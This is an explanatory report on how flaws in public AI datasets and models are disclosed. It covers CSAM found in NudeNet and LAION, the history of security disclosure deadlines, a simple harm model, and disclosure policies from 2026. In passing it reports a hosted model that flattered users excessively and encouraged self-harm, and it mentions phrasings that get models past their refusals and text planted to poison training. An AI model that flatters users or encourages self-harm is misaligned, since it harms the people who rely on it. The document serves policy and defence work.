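# Disclosure norms for harmful content and flaws in public AI datasets and models

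## What counts as a flaw, and who is involved when one is reported?

Disclosure norms are the customs and rules people follow when they find a problem in something others use. They cover whom to tell, how long to wait before publishing, and how much to publish. The best-known norms come from computer security, where they developed over decades of argument about software bugs. People now face the same decisions when they find problems in the datasets used to train artificial intelligence (AI) systems, or in the trained models, many of which anyone can download.

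A student might download a public image dataset for a course project and scan it before training a model. The scanner computes a perceptual hash of each picture, a short fingerprint that stays nearly the same after resizing or small edits, and compares it with the hashes of known illegal images. If the scanner flags one file as probable child sexual abuse material (CSAM), what may the student lawfully do with that file, and whom should she tell?

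Mark Russo, a mobile app developer, was in a similar position to hers. According to 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data*, he uploaded a widely used training dataset to his Google Drive without knowing that it contained CSAM, and Google suspended his accounts. He reported the dataset to a child safety organisation, which eventually led to its removal. He still could not get into his accounts for months.

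### Datasets and models that anyone can obtain

A public dataset is a collection of text, images or other records that its makers put online for others to use, usually to train or test models. Some image datasets hold the pictures themselves, so anyone who downloads the full dataset has copies of them. NudeNet, which researchers use to build nudity detectors, contains more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and pornography sites, and the file-sharing site Academic Torrents offered it from June 2019. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports nearly 680 images in NudeNet that the charity knew or suspected to be CSAM or other abusive material of minors.

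Other datasets hold web addresses and captions instead of images. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the makers of one such dataset, DataComp CommonPool, compiled its 12.8 billion entries. They took snapshots of the web from the nonprofit archive Common Crawl and extracted each image's address and descriptive text. They downloaded the images to filter them and remove duplicates, then published a table that lists each image's address, caption and some metadata, such as its size and hash. A user who wants the images runs a script that visits every address and downloads whatever is there that day. LAION-5B, an older dataset in which a researcher found CSAM in 2023, has the same form.

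The form of a dataset determines who can remove what. The maintainer of a list of image addresses can delete a row, but the picture stays on the website it came from. The website's owner can delete the picture, which leaves later users with a dead link, but earlier users still have the copies they downloaded. Each can refer a complaint to the other. Hong and colleagues recount that when someone found their medical records in LAION-5B, one of its makers replied that the website was responsible, because the curators "are not hosting any of these images". The files were indeed hosted elsewhere, but for CSAM that distinction may offer no legal protection. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, report that official guidance in England and Wales and in the United States treats data that someone can convert into an image as equivalent to the image.

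Models also come in two forms. A company can keep a model on its own servers and let people use it through an app or a programming interface. Or it can release an open-weight model, publishing the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. After an update to the hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI also published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If someone finds a comparable flaw in that model, OpenAI can publish a better one, but it has no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they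 have. Users can also switch off any filters that came with the model and retrain it to behave differently.

Hosting creates two problems for people who report flaws. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) point out in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that users of a hosted model often cannot tell which version they are using, and that nobody outside the company can reproduce a flaw once the company has fixed it. With open weights, people can still check the flaw, but they can also still exploit it.

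### Flaw, vulnerability, hazard, incident

The terms come from several professions and overlap. *Flaw* is the broadest. Its definition in the table follows *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting form.

| Term | Meaning | Example in a dataset | Example in a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw | A condition or behaviour that allows a violation of a safety, security or content policy, written or unwritten | A blurring tool misses faces that the maintainer meant to hide | A chatbot encourages self-harm, against its developer's rules |
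| Vulnerability | A flaw that someone could exploit on purpose | A text collection contains a working password | A certain phrasing reliably gets a model past its refusals |
| Hazard | A set of conditions that could lead to harm, whether or not anyone intends it | Scanned CVs with home addresses sit in data that developers will train on | A model gets children's drug doses wrong, and a clinic is about to adopt it |
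| Incident | An event in which harm, loss or a policy violation has already happened | A patient's medical records have gone out to everyone who downloaded the collection | An image model has produced sexual pictures of a real person, and a classmate has shared them |

One problem can fit several rows. A working password in a dataset is already a flaw, a vulnerability and a hazard, and it leads to an incident if a stranger logs in with it.

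Security professionals mostly use the term *vulnerability*, which is narrower than *flaw*. MITRE, which runs the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, defines a vulnerability as a problem that results from an exploitable weakness and harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. A hiring model that marks down women fits that definition badly, because it doesn't involve a break-in. Cattell and his co-authors introduced *flaw* to cover such cases, but they define it as unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the design. That limits the term to models and makes it depend on what the developer wrote down about each model's purpose. An illegal photograph in a dataset is not model behaviour, so the wider definition from Longpre and colleagues is more useful for datasets.

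The line between hazard and incident is also open to dispute. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) gives the definitions of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard could plausibly lead to an incident. Under these definitions, someone might class an abuse image as only a hazard if nobody has yet trained on the dataset that contains it. Longpre and colleagues count a policy violation as an incident, which seems the better reading here because each further copy of such an image wrongs the child in it, whether or not any model is trained on it.

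Not every error is a flaw worth reporting. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. Everyone expects it to miss some spam, so a report of one missed message is of little use, while a report that describes an easy way to get any message past the filter is valuable. Developers regard some other outputs as unacceptable even if they occur only once. For behaviour between these extremes, the finder has to show how often it occurs, which the finder of an ordinary software bug seldom has to do.

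With datasets the usual trouble is contamination, meaning material that should not be there. It has five main kinds:

- Illegal images, above all CSAM, reach a dataset when its makers collect pictures from the web faster than anyone can look at them.
- Personal data comes in the same way: Hong and colleagues found credit card and passport numbers in CommonPool and estimated that at least 136,000 of its images show people's CVs.
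- Passwords and access keys turn up in text and code that their owners published by mistake.
- Planted text is material that someone puts online on purpose so that models trained on it will behave as the planter wishes.
- Test questions, if they leak into training data, inflate a model's scores on the test; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves the term "data contamination" for this kind alone.

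### Who can do what

Software security has a settled list of the parties involved in disclosure. *Understanding CVD*, part of a handbook from the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, names a finder, a reporter (often the same person), a vendor who makes the product, deployers who have to install the fix, and in some cases a coordinator. Datasets involve more people, and Hong and colleagues distinguish eleven roles, from the person in a photograph to the person a finished model makes a decision about. Seven parties matter for disclosure.

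The finder is someone outside the organisation that made the dataset or model. She can document, report and publish the flaw, but she cannot change the official copy and rarely knows who else has a copy. The maintainer, who published the dataset or model, can delete rows, issue a new version or put a warning on the page. Some maintainers do not want to fix the flaw. Mai and colleagues observe that services for making fake nude pictures profit from the capability a researcher would report, so notifying them encourages evasion rather than repair.

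A host such as Hugging Face stores and distributes datasets and models made by others. It can take down a page, but it cannot remove copies on other sites or on users' machines. It may also struggle to judge a complaint. If a woman reports that a model it hosts exists to produce sexual images of her, the obvious check is to run the model, but Mai and colleagues warn that this risks creating new intimate images of her.

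Downstream users are people who have downloaded the dataset or model, along with those who build on their work. They can delete a file, switch to a clean version or retrain, but only if they hear about the flaw. Deleting a picture does not change a model already trained on it, and Casper and colleagues describe the knowledge a model has absorbed as hard to remove.

A coordinator passes a report to everyone affected and helps them agree on a publication date. It relies on persuasion and has no access to anyone's files. Mai and colleagues find no body comparable to CERT/CC for the misuse of generative AI. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel propose creating one that would send reports to data providers, developers, hosts, app makers and government agencies, and after a delay to the public.

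The authorities are police, prosecutors and regulators. Hotlines that take reports of CSAM, such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain, have a closely related role. Police can investigate whoever made or spread an image, and hotlines can have experts examine it, but neither can repair a dataset. Students and dataset maintainers generally cannot lawfully examine such images themselves.

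The people depicted or named in the data have the most at stake and the least power. They can ask for removal, and Hugging Face has integrated a tool from the company Spawning AI for people who want to search CommonPool and remove their own information. But Hong and colleagues object that people have to know, or at least suspect, that they are among the 12.8 billion entries before they can use it.

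### Ways of disclosing

Coordinated disclosure means first telling those who can fix a flaw, then publishing it on an agreed or announced date. CERT/CC has coordinated such disclosures since 1988. Its *CERT Guide to CVD* describes the process as gathering information from finders, sharing it among the parties concerned, and then disclosing the flaw and its remedies to others, including the public. The time between the private report and publication is called the embargo. In full disclosure, there is no embargo, and the finder publishes all the details immediately.

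Some AI researchers have adopted coordinated disclosure. Before releasing *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of how unsafe training images affect image generators, the researchers sent each model's results to its provider, so that the provider could review them and apply mitigations.

A safe harbor is a promise or a law that protects people who follow stated rules from bans, lawsuits or prosecution. It usually covers good-faith research, which is testing intended to find and fix flaws and designed to avoid harm. Longpre and Appel ask AI companies to commit not to take legal action against a researcher without evidence that she broke the company's rules for testing. Such a promise binds only the company that makes it, so a prosecutor could still bring charges.

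### Copies and evidence

An embargo makes sense when a fix is on its way to the people who need it. A software vendor writes a patch during the embargo and deployers install it, so many systems are protected by the time attackers read about the flaw. Datasets and open-weight models can't be fixed this way because nobody can recall the copies. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection sent a removal notice to Academic Torrents, and the images it had identified in the NudeNet dataset are no longer available there, but the notice did not remove copies that researchers had already downloaded. By then, the Centre had counted more than 250 academic works that cited NudeNet, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. In a sample of 50 of them, 13 had used the dataset itself and 29 had relied on the classifier.

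Some evidence is illegal to hold. Someone who finds an ordinary software bug attaches a sample that triggers it, and the vendor runs the sample to confirm the report. But creating, possessing and sharing CSAM is a crime in most jurisdictions, according to *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (2025), and Longpre and colleagues caution that even possessing or submitting documentary evidence of it may be illegal. Their form therefore opens with a question about whether the report involves CSAM, and if it does, directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting the report. If the student emails the flagged file to the dataset's maintainer as proof, she may be committing an offence.

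## What did software security learn about when to publish a flaw?

Until the early 1990s, most embargoes on software flaws had no end date. Someone who found a flaw told the vendor quietly or, from 1988, told CERT (now CERT/CC), which checked the report, alerted the vendor and published once there was a fix. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2001) explained that because CERT waited for a fix, a vendor could keep a flaw quiet indefinitely by doing nothing. Some vendors threatened people who wanted to go public, and many flaws went unfixed for years.

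In February 1994 two members of a mailing list about the commercial internet discussed one such case. Barry Shein, whose message John Hawkinson (1994) quoted in his reply, had told CERT on 10 July 1993 how intruders were using a network device on Unix machines to capture other people's login sessions. CERT issued a public warning about seven months later. By Shein's account, intruders broke into "tens of thousands" of sites in the meantime, and little else happened. Hawkinson wrote that intruders had used the same device against his site in mid-October. Although CERT recommended against it, his site announced the break-in, and administrators elsewhere then wrote to say that they had been attacked too. These are two men's accounts, without CERT's side, but they suggest that secrecy kept victims from sharing what they knew with each other.

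### The mailing lists and the RFPolicy

Bugtraq, a mailing list that Scott Chasin started in late 1993, did the opposite. Anyone could join, and members discussed Unix security holes in detail, including how to exploit them. *Usage guidelines for BUGTRAQ* (1996), the posting rules written by its moderator, Aleph One, expressly invited exploit programs.

Hartman (1994), in *disclosure list announcement*, reported a straw poll of Bugtraq subscribers in which few wanted everything published at once. Of the 25 people who gave usable answers, seven favoured full disclosure in stages or after a set time. Three would publish everything except trivial exploits, and three more wanted full disclosure and mentioned no conditions. Two opposed full disclosure, two preferred partial disclosure, one was somewhere in the middle, and seven stated no preference. The sample is tiny and self-selected, but staged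 or delayed disclosure evidently had supporters long before large companies made it their policy.

In June 2000 a hacker who called himself rain forest puppy wrote down such a compromise in *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure* (2000). Vendors kept complaining that they never had a chance to respond, or that some unwritten rule required advance notice, and he announced the rules he would follow from then on. That October he described the second version, *RFPolicy v2.0* (2000), as looser on time and stricter on communication.

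Rain forest puppy's *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0* gave a maintainer five working days to answer the finder's first email and then required an update at least every five working days. If the maintainer went silent, the finder could publish. The five-day limit applied only to communication, so a maintainer who stayed in touch could take as long as the repair reasonably required. Rain forest puppy argued that anyone who published part of the information about a flaw should publish all of it, because once people knew the flaw existed, other researchers were likely to find it and might not follow his policy.

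Some people came to think Bugtraq had changed for the worse, and in July 2002 they announced an unmoderated rival in *New security mailing list.. full-disclosure* (2002).

### Culp, Schneier and "information anarchy"

By 2001 the dispute had reached Microsoft, where the manager of the security response centre wrote *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (Culp, 2001). Over the previous year, five worms, programs that spread from machine to machine unaided, had done billions of dollars of damage. Each used a flaw that somebody had already published step-by-step instructions for exploiting. Some of the worms' writers had copied the published code, down to the file names.

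Culp also rejected the claimed benefits of publishing exploits. He argued that administrators need only the patch, and that publication had not frightened users into protecting themselves. Vendors had released the patches as much as a year before the worms appeared, but few people had installed them.

His evidence supports the claim that published exploits make attacks easier. It is weaker support for long secrecy, because by his own account the fixes were already out when the worms struck. He wanted finders to tell the vendor, help while it wrote the patch, and then publish which products were affected, how serious the flaw was and what users should do, without including instructions for attack.

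Replying a month later, Schneier agreed that finders should give vendors a few weeks' notice and that handing out easy-to-use attack tools was wrong. He also opposed publishing flaws in critical systems that nobody can easily fix. But he argued for publishing more detail, because a vendor can dismiss a vague warning as unproven, and outsiders can't check that a patch works without code that demonstrates the flaw. He cited Niels Ferguson, who found a flaw in Intel's video encryption and withheld it for fear of prosecution under US copyright law. Intel called the break "theoretical", and customers couldn't judge who was right.

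Schneier also claimed, without giving measurements, that full disclosure had led an industry that used to ignore flaws to fix them as quickly as possible.

### The argument as a sum

He did provide a way to compare policies. He pictured the danger from a flaw as a curve over time, which rises as more people learn of the flaw and falls when a patch appears. By this measure, the best policy is the one with the smallest area under the curve.

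A formula with two flat steps captures most of this. Let *a* be the harm per day while the flaw is secret, done by attackers who found it on their own. Let *b* be the harm per day once the details are public and there is still no fix. Count days from the private report. If the finder publishes on day *T* and the fix arrives on day *F*, then

total harm = *a* · min(*T*, *F*) + *b* · max(0, *F* − *T*)

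The first term covers the days when the flaw is secret, until it is published or fixed, whichever comes first. The second term covers the days when anyone can read about the flaw but nobody can repair it, and is zero if the fix comes before publication.

The table applies the formula to four invented cases. The vendor meets its deadline in the second case and misses it by a month in the third.

| Policy | Publication (*T*) | Fix (*F*) | Harm if *a* = 1, *b* = 10 | Harm if *a* = 3, *b* = 10 |
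|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy with no deadline | After the fix | Day 180 | 180 | 540 |
| 90-day deadline, met | Day 90 | Day 85 | 85 | 255 |
| 90-day deadline, missed | Day 90 | Day 120 | 390 | 570 |
| Immediate publication | Day 0 | Day 20 | 200 | 200 |

With *a* = 1, the deadline is clearly the best choice if the vendor meets it, and immediate publication is slightly worse than secrecy. If three times as much harm happens during the secret period, immediate publication becomes the best choice. The ranking depends only on the ratio of *b* to *a*. With these dates, immediate publication beats open-ended secrecy when *b* is less than nine times *a*, and beats a met deadline when *b* is less than 4.25 times *a*. Culp's worms are a reason to think *b* is large. Full-disclosure supporters replied that attackers often know of a flaw months or years before the vendor does, which suggests that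 *a* is not small.

The dates depend heavily on the assumption that vendors hurry when they face publication. Suppose the vendor needs 60 days whatever anyone does. With the original rates, harm is then 60 under secrecy and 600 under immediate publication. Whenever *b* is greater than *a* and the finder's choice doesn't affect the vendor's speed, publishing before the fix increases harm.

A deadline is attractive because it works as a threat, and it adds no harm if the vendor believes it and acts in time. If the vendor misses the deadline by 30 days, however, the harm in the table rises to 390, more than double the harm under secrecy. On these numbers, setting a deadline for every report still causes less harm overall than secrecy, as long as fewer than about 31% of vendors miss by that much.

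The formula also leaves out harm after day *F*, which is its least realistic feature. The worms Culp wrote about damaged machines whose owners had not installed patches that were already available. A flaw that nobody can fix, such as an image in a dataset that thousands of people have copied, has no day *F*.

### Do deadlines make vendors faster?

The best-known measurement of vendors' behaviour is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), by Arora, Krishnan and colleagues. They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq, and estimated that a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to appear on a given day once a flaw was public. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors were quicker than closed-source ones.

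That supports the claim that publication speeds up repair. If the daily chance of a patch is constant, multiplying it by 2.5 cuts an average wait of 180 days to 72, whereas the invented example above assumed a cut to 20. At 72 days, immediate publication beats secrecy only if *b* is less than 2.5 times *a*, a much harder condition to meet than the one at 20 days. So the study is better evidence that vendors respond to pressure than that finders should publish immediately.

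The study was also limited because disclosure was not randomly assigned. The flaws that became public may have differed from the rest in ways that also affected how quickly vendors repaired them. The study measured when vendors released patches, but could not measure how many people attackers harmed before then.

In practice, finders settled on deadlines of various lengths. By 2001 CERT gave vendors 45 days, while Microsoft was proposing a 30-day period of secrecy. 45 days is still the sample value in CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Templates for Reporters*. The most influential deadline of the following decade was the 90 days set by Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, much of it made by other companies.

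Before Google's Project Zero existed, its researchers spent over a decade letting vendors decide when to disclose a flaw. Many fixes took more than six months and some never came (Project Zero, 2019), so the team told every vendor that it would publish after 90 days. It has since revised this rule several times. In 2020, it began waiting the full 90 days even if a fix was out sooner, partly so that vendors would patch more thoroughly and customers would have time to install the fix (ITPro, *Google's Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures*).

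| From | Project Zero's rule |
|---|---|
| February 2015 | 90 days, plus up to 14 more if the vendor commits to shipping a fix in that time |
| 2020 | Publication on day 90 by default, even if the fix came earlier |
| 2021 | 90 days to produce a fix, then 30 days for users to install it |
| July 2025 | In addition, a public notice within about a week that a report exists |
| November 2026 | Publication on day 90 in nearly all cases, falling to day 60 in February 2027 and day 30 in January 2028 |

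Vendors have mostly complied. Between February 2015 and July 2025, Project Zero counted 1,927 reports under the deadline. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and another 238 in the grace period. Project Zero published the remaining 60 without a patch. That miss rate, about 3%, is far below the 31% at which deadlines stop being worthwhile in the example. Even if fixes made in the grace period counted as misses, the rate would be about 15%.

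Google's own team compiled these figures, and they have no comparison group. They also come from reports of unusually high quality, sent mostly to companies with large security staffs. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors fix the flaws it reports before those reported by others, so part of the speed may come from longer waits for finders who set no deadline. The figures don't show how a volunteer who maintains an image dataset on weekends, and has little in common with Apple's security team, would respond to the same kind of report.

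Project Zero has also argued that *b* is not much larger than *a* for the flaws it publishes unfixed. It reasoned that an attacker usually needs to combine several flaws to take over a device, and that anyone skilled enough to turn one report into a reliable attack could have found another way in. This was plausible in 2019, but it depends on expertise being scarce, and the team no longer assumed that by 2026.

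### How often do two people find the same flaw?

How long a flaw should be withheld depends heavily on how likely someone else is to find it. A long embargo does little harm if nobody else is likely to find the flaw, but every week of delay matters if an attacker will probably find it next month.

Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how often outsiders find a flaw that someone has kept secret, and they reached very different figures. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied data on more than 200 exploits for flaws that the vendor didn't know about when the exploit was written. The flaws stayed unknown to the public for 6.9 years on average. Ablon and Bogart estimated that outsiders would find and disclose about 5.7% of a given stock of such flaws in a year.

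In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris counted duplicate reports among more than 4,300 vulnerabilities from the public records of software such as the Chrome and Firefox browsers and Android. Between 15% and 20% of the vulnerabilities had at least two independent finders within a year. For Android, the share was 13.9% within 60 days and 20% within 90 days.

Over a 90-day embargo, RAND's rate comes to roughly 1.4%, against 20% for Android. The rates probably differ because the two teams could observe different flaws. RAND studied a private collection of working exploits, whose owners had reason to keep flaws that others would struggle to find. Herr and his co-authors studied products that many people search at the same time, often for cash rewards, so two people are more likely to find the same flaw.

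Neither study observed attackers directly. If a criminal group and a government both know about a flaw and keep quiet, neither RAND's method nor a tally of bug reports counts the overlap. And when two friendly researchers report the same flaw, the rediscovery harms no one. A rediscovery rate therefore indicates how likely somebody else is to know about a flaw, while *a* depends on who that is and what they do with it.

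### Flaws that many vendors share

The discussion so far has assumed a single vendor. Many flaws are in a component or design that several companies use, and disclosure then needs a common date. People in the field call this multi-party disclosure.

Suppose three vendors share a flaw and can have patches ready on days 30, 60 and 120. If each releases its patch as soon as it is ready, the first patch reveals the flaw, because attackers can compare the old code with the new. If harm to each vendor's unpatched users is *a* = 1 per day while the flaw is secret and *b* = 10 per day once attackers know it, the harm is 30 for the first group, 330 for the second and 930 for the third, or 1,290 in all. If all three vendors release on day 120 instead, the total is 360, but the first vendor's users wait 90 days longer than necessary to protect the other vendors' users.

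The arrangement works only if everyone involved keeps the flaw secret. If news gets out on day 30, most of the gain is lost, and each further company that learns of the flaw makes a leak more likely. Project Zero has seen several problems when people share reports under embargo, including leaks, slower patching and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. By default, it does not share its own reports with affected third parties. In 2001, Schneier objected to a related practice at CERT, which gave vendors 45 days but told its paying subscribers immediately, creating a privileged group of insiders.

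Project Zero kept Spectre and Meltdown under such an embargo for 216 days instead of 90. These flaws in processor design let a program read memory it should not see, and they affected chipmakers, operating systems and cloud companies together. Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* reports only five such exceptions in 12 years.

Supply chains can delay a fix after it has been written. A company that makes a graphics chip may fix its driver promptly, while the phone makers that use the driver take months to pass the fix on. Willis (2025), announcing Project Zero's trial of early notices, called this the "upstream patch gap". Since July 2025 the team has published a notice soon after each report, giving the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires. The notices omit technical details, but a phone maker that sees its supplier listed can ask about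 the fix.

Rain forest puppy had called partial warnings futile, but Willis disagreed. He argued that any complex program contains flaws, so learning that one exists doesn't help an attacker. The entries are coarse, and a typical one reads "Apple" and "Image Codecs". But he assumes that searching a named component takes a lot of work, and dozens of entries for the same component do narrow the search. The trial has since become permanent policy.

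One attack can work on many companies' AI models. Longpre and colleagues found that companies that receive a report of such an attack do not pass it on by default, so the finder has to notify every developer separately. For ordinary software, the AI company Anthropic has promised in *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* to try to notify every affected maintainer before publishing a flaw found in many projects.

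### Shorter windows in 2026

AI systems that find flaws have changed several factors in deciding when to publish them, and disclosure policies have begun to change in response. In July 2026 Microsoft released fixes for a record of more than 600 vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026), and the US government said it had begun taking reports at a new clearinghouse for AI vulnerabilities. Tom's Hardware's *Standard 90-day vulnerability disclosure policy is likely dead thanks to AI* reported an expert's warning that AI could use a patch to create an attack in 30 minutes.

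Project Zero changed its disclosure rule on 13 November. Silvanovich (2026) writes in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year, and that it expects attackers to find the same ones sooner. Project Zero also stopped waiting 30 days for users to install a patch before it describes the flaw. Attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so withholding the description protects users only briefly and may give them a false sense of safety.

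Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the company's 90-day disclosure window for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. The new window will be 30 days for flaws of high and critical severity and 45 days for the rest. Anthropic says it sees more rediscovery of flaws as models improve, but it gives no figures.

The two policies rest on similar diagnoses but differ in important ways. Anthropic will still wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, a pause that Project Zero has abandoned as pointless. Anthropic also sets the deadline by severity. Silvanovich rejects that because a flaw's severity affects how much damage attackers can do with it but not how soon they will find it. Silvanovich is right that a mild flaw is no safer from discovery. In the sum, though, harm per day (*a*) is the chance that attackers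 have the flaw multiplied by the damage they can do with it, so a severe flaw has a higher *a* and deserves more of a vendor's time.

More rediscovery does not by itself determine which policy does the least harm. If AI triples *a* and also triples *b*, because people can attack a published flaw faster, every total in the table triples and the ranking stays the same. Shorter deadlines reduce harm if vendors can meet them. With a 30-day deadline and the original rates, harm is 28 if the vendor fixes the flaw on day 28. If the vendor still takes 85 days, harm is 580, nearly seven times what it was under the 90-day rule.

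As of 3 November 2026, Project Zero's public log, *Reporting Transparency*, listed 57 of that year's reports as closed. Vendors had fixed 19 of them within 30 days and a total of 36 within 60 days. Three fixes took longer than 90 days, and six other reports had passed the deadline without a fix. At that pace, a 60-day deadline would have led Project Zero to publish 21 of the 57 flaws before they were fixed, and a 30-day deadline would have raised that to 38.

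Those fix times come from companies working to a 90-day deadline, and many seem to depend on release schedules. Apple closed eight reports on the same day in October, and Samsung closed five on another day. Companies that release fixes in batches could perhaps release them more often. But dozens of recent reports were still open, and the slow ones will make the recorded times worse.

Vendors told Project Zero that cutting the deadline abruptly would expose users while companies were still improving their processes. They also warned that staff would fix whatever was due soonest ahead of more serious flaws, and that some companies would stop trying if they could not meet the deadline. The team accepted this and phased in the change over 14 months. Anthropic made exceptions for critical infrastructure and for flaws in shared technical specifications, where it will agree a timetable with the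 vendor. It also disclosed that some of its reports of serious flaws had already gone unpublished for more than 90 days, and gave those maintainers another 30 days.

### Announcing a weakness and withholding the method

Three weeks later, on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. No deadline of this kind could have worked for these flaws. According to the companies' joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

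Months earlier Anthropic had done the reverse. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks in detail, one on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and one on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use, so *b* was close to zero and publishing the details risked little harm. It also let people check the work. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that for a complete break like the one on HAWK, a researcher can simply send the code and let anyone confirm that it recovers the keys.

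In December the conditions were different because the fix is a move to newer standards, based on different mathematics, that everyone who uses the old cryptography has to make. Even after speeding up their plans, Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish in the first half of 2027. Publishing the method after 90 days would leave most of the internet exposed to the higher rate of harm for a long time. Complete silence would give nobody a reason to hurry. A warning without the method is meant to speed up the fix while keeping the daily harm low.

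The announcement has drawbacks that participants in the older debate would have recognised. Every capable rival learns from it that a search will succeed, which is rain forest puppy's objection to partial alerts. Two companies succeeded independently, which suggests that a third could, and they acknowledge that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research. Outsiders also have to take the claim on trust, much as Intel's customers did in 2001.

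Vagueness also left room for alarm. On 2 December, three days before the companies explained themselves, the US government urged a faster move to the new standards. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets. The joint statement gives no date for releasing the methods.

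## How was illegal material in public image datasets found and reported?

In June 2020 two researchers posted a draft paper about abusive labels and non-consensual photographs in large image datasets. The press covered it, and by late July the makers of one dataset had withdrawn their dataset. The people who first audited such datasets did not follow the usual routine for software flaws, which is to report the problem privately, set a deadline and then publish.

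That dataset was 80 Million Tiny Images, which dated from 2006. Its creators, at MIT and New York University, had collected pictures from search engines and labelled them with nouns, including slurs, from WordNet, a database of English words. Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large image datasets*, noted that nobody had audited it before. VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reports that nearly 2,000 pictures were labelled with one racial slur. The creators apologised and asked other researchers to stop using the dataset and delete their copies.

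Prabhu and Birhane published the offensive labels with counts but were more careful with some of the photographs. In ImageNet, a better-known dataset, they had found pictures of women taken without consent. Using face search engines, they easily found the names of women in such pictures, including teachers and medical professionals. They say they alerted the curators and withheld further detail about how many such pictures there were and where, because publicity might send people looking. Unlike a list of slurs, directions to the photographs could have given people a new way to do harm, by leading strangers to the women in them.

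### The first audit of a LAION dataset

Christoph Schuhmann, a German schoolteacher, founded the nonprofit LAION in 2021 to build open datasets and models. He did so partly to keep a handful of powerful companies from controlling AI, according to *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023). LAION-400M, an early dataset, listed about 414 million image addresses with captions. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) published an audit of it, *Multimodal datasets*, within weeks of its release.

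They began with the way LAION had chosen its entries. LAION used CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns a picture or a sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding. If *u* is the embedding of a picture and *v* that of its caption, the model scores the pair as

similarity = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

which is higher the better the caption fits. LAION kept pairs that scored at least 0.3. Birhane and her co-authors tried the rule on a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins. A caption that called her an astronaut scored 0.28, so the rule would have discarded it. One that called her a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit scored 0.31 and would have passed.

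LAION had also used CLIP to flag pictures as unsafe for work, and said that less than 1% of the dataset was unsafe. The auditors searched the captions for three words with no sexual meaning, and found that 16%, 28% and 34% of the matching entries also had one of seven explicit terms in the caption or address. For the last word, 11,782 entries had such a term, and LAION had flagged 164 of them. These shares may be much too high, because one of the seven terms was "hot", and if the search matched parts of words, it also counted every address containing "photo". Better evidence comes from LAION's own search page, where harmless queries brought up pornography and scenes of rape.

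Birhane and colleagues had to look at those results to gather them, and they describe nausea and headaches. They worked away from their offices so that co-workers would not see their screens. They blurred the pictures by hand and put them in an appendix behind a blank page. They wrote that some of the data was illegal, including images of sexual abuse, and warned that larger versions of the dataset were coming. They suggested restricting such datasets to non-commercial research while people studied and cleaned them.

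LAION went ahead with LAION-5B, which is 14 times as large as LAION-400M, and the smaller dataset stayed online until December 2023. LAION knew about the risk. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023) quotes a 2021 chat in which LAION's lead engineer told a researcher that the team had tried to remove illegal links, but "there's no guarantee all of them are out."

The warning may have had so little effect partly because nobody could quantify the problem. David Thiel, who later did, told Hendrix (2023) in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* that everything known until then was anecdotal. People had seen suspicious captions but could not lawfully look for the pictures behind them.

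### Counting the images without looking at them

Thiel was chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied abuse of online platforms. He began investigating LAION-5B around September 2023, after AI researcher Alex Champandard reported a suspicious entry. Champandard had also found an earlier complaint about an entry, made to Hugging Face in August 2022. A LAION engineer replied in March 2023 that the link was dead but he had removed it anyway because of its caption.

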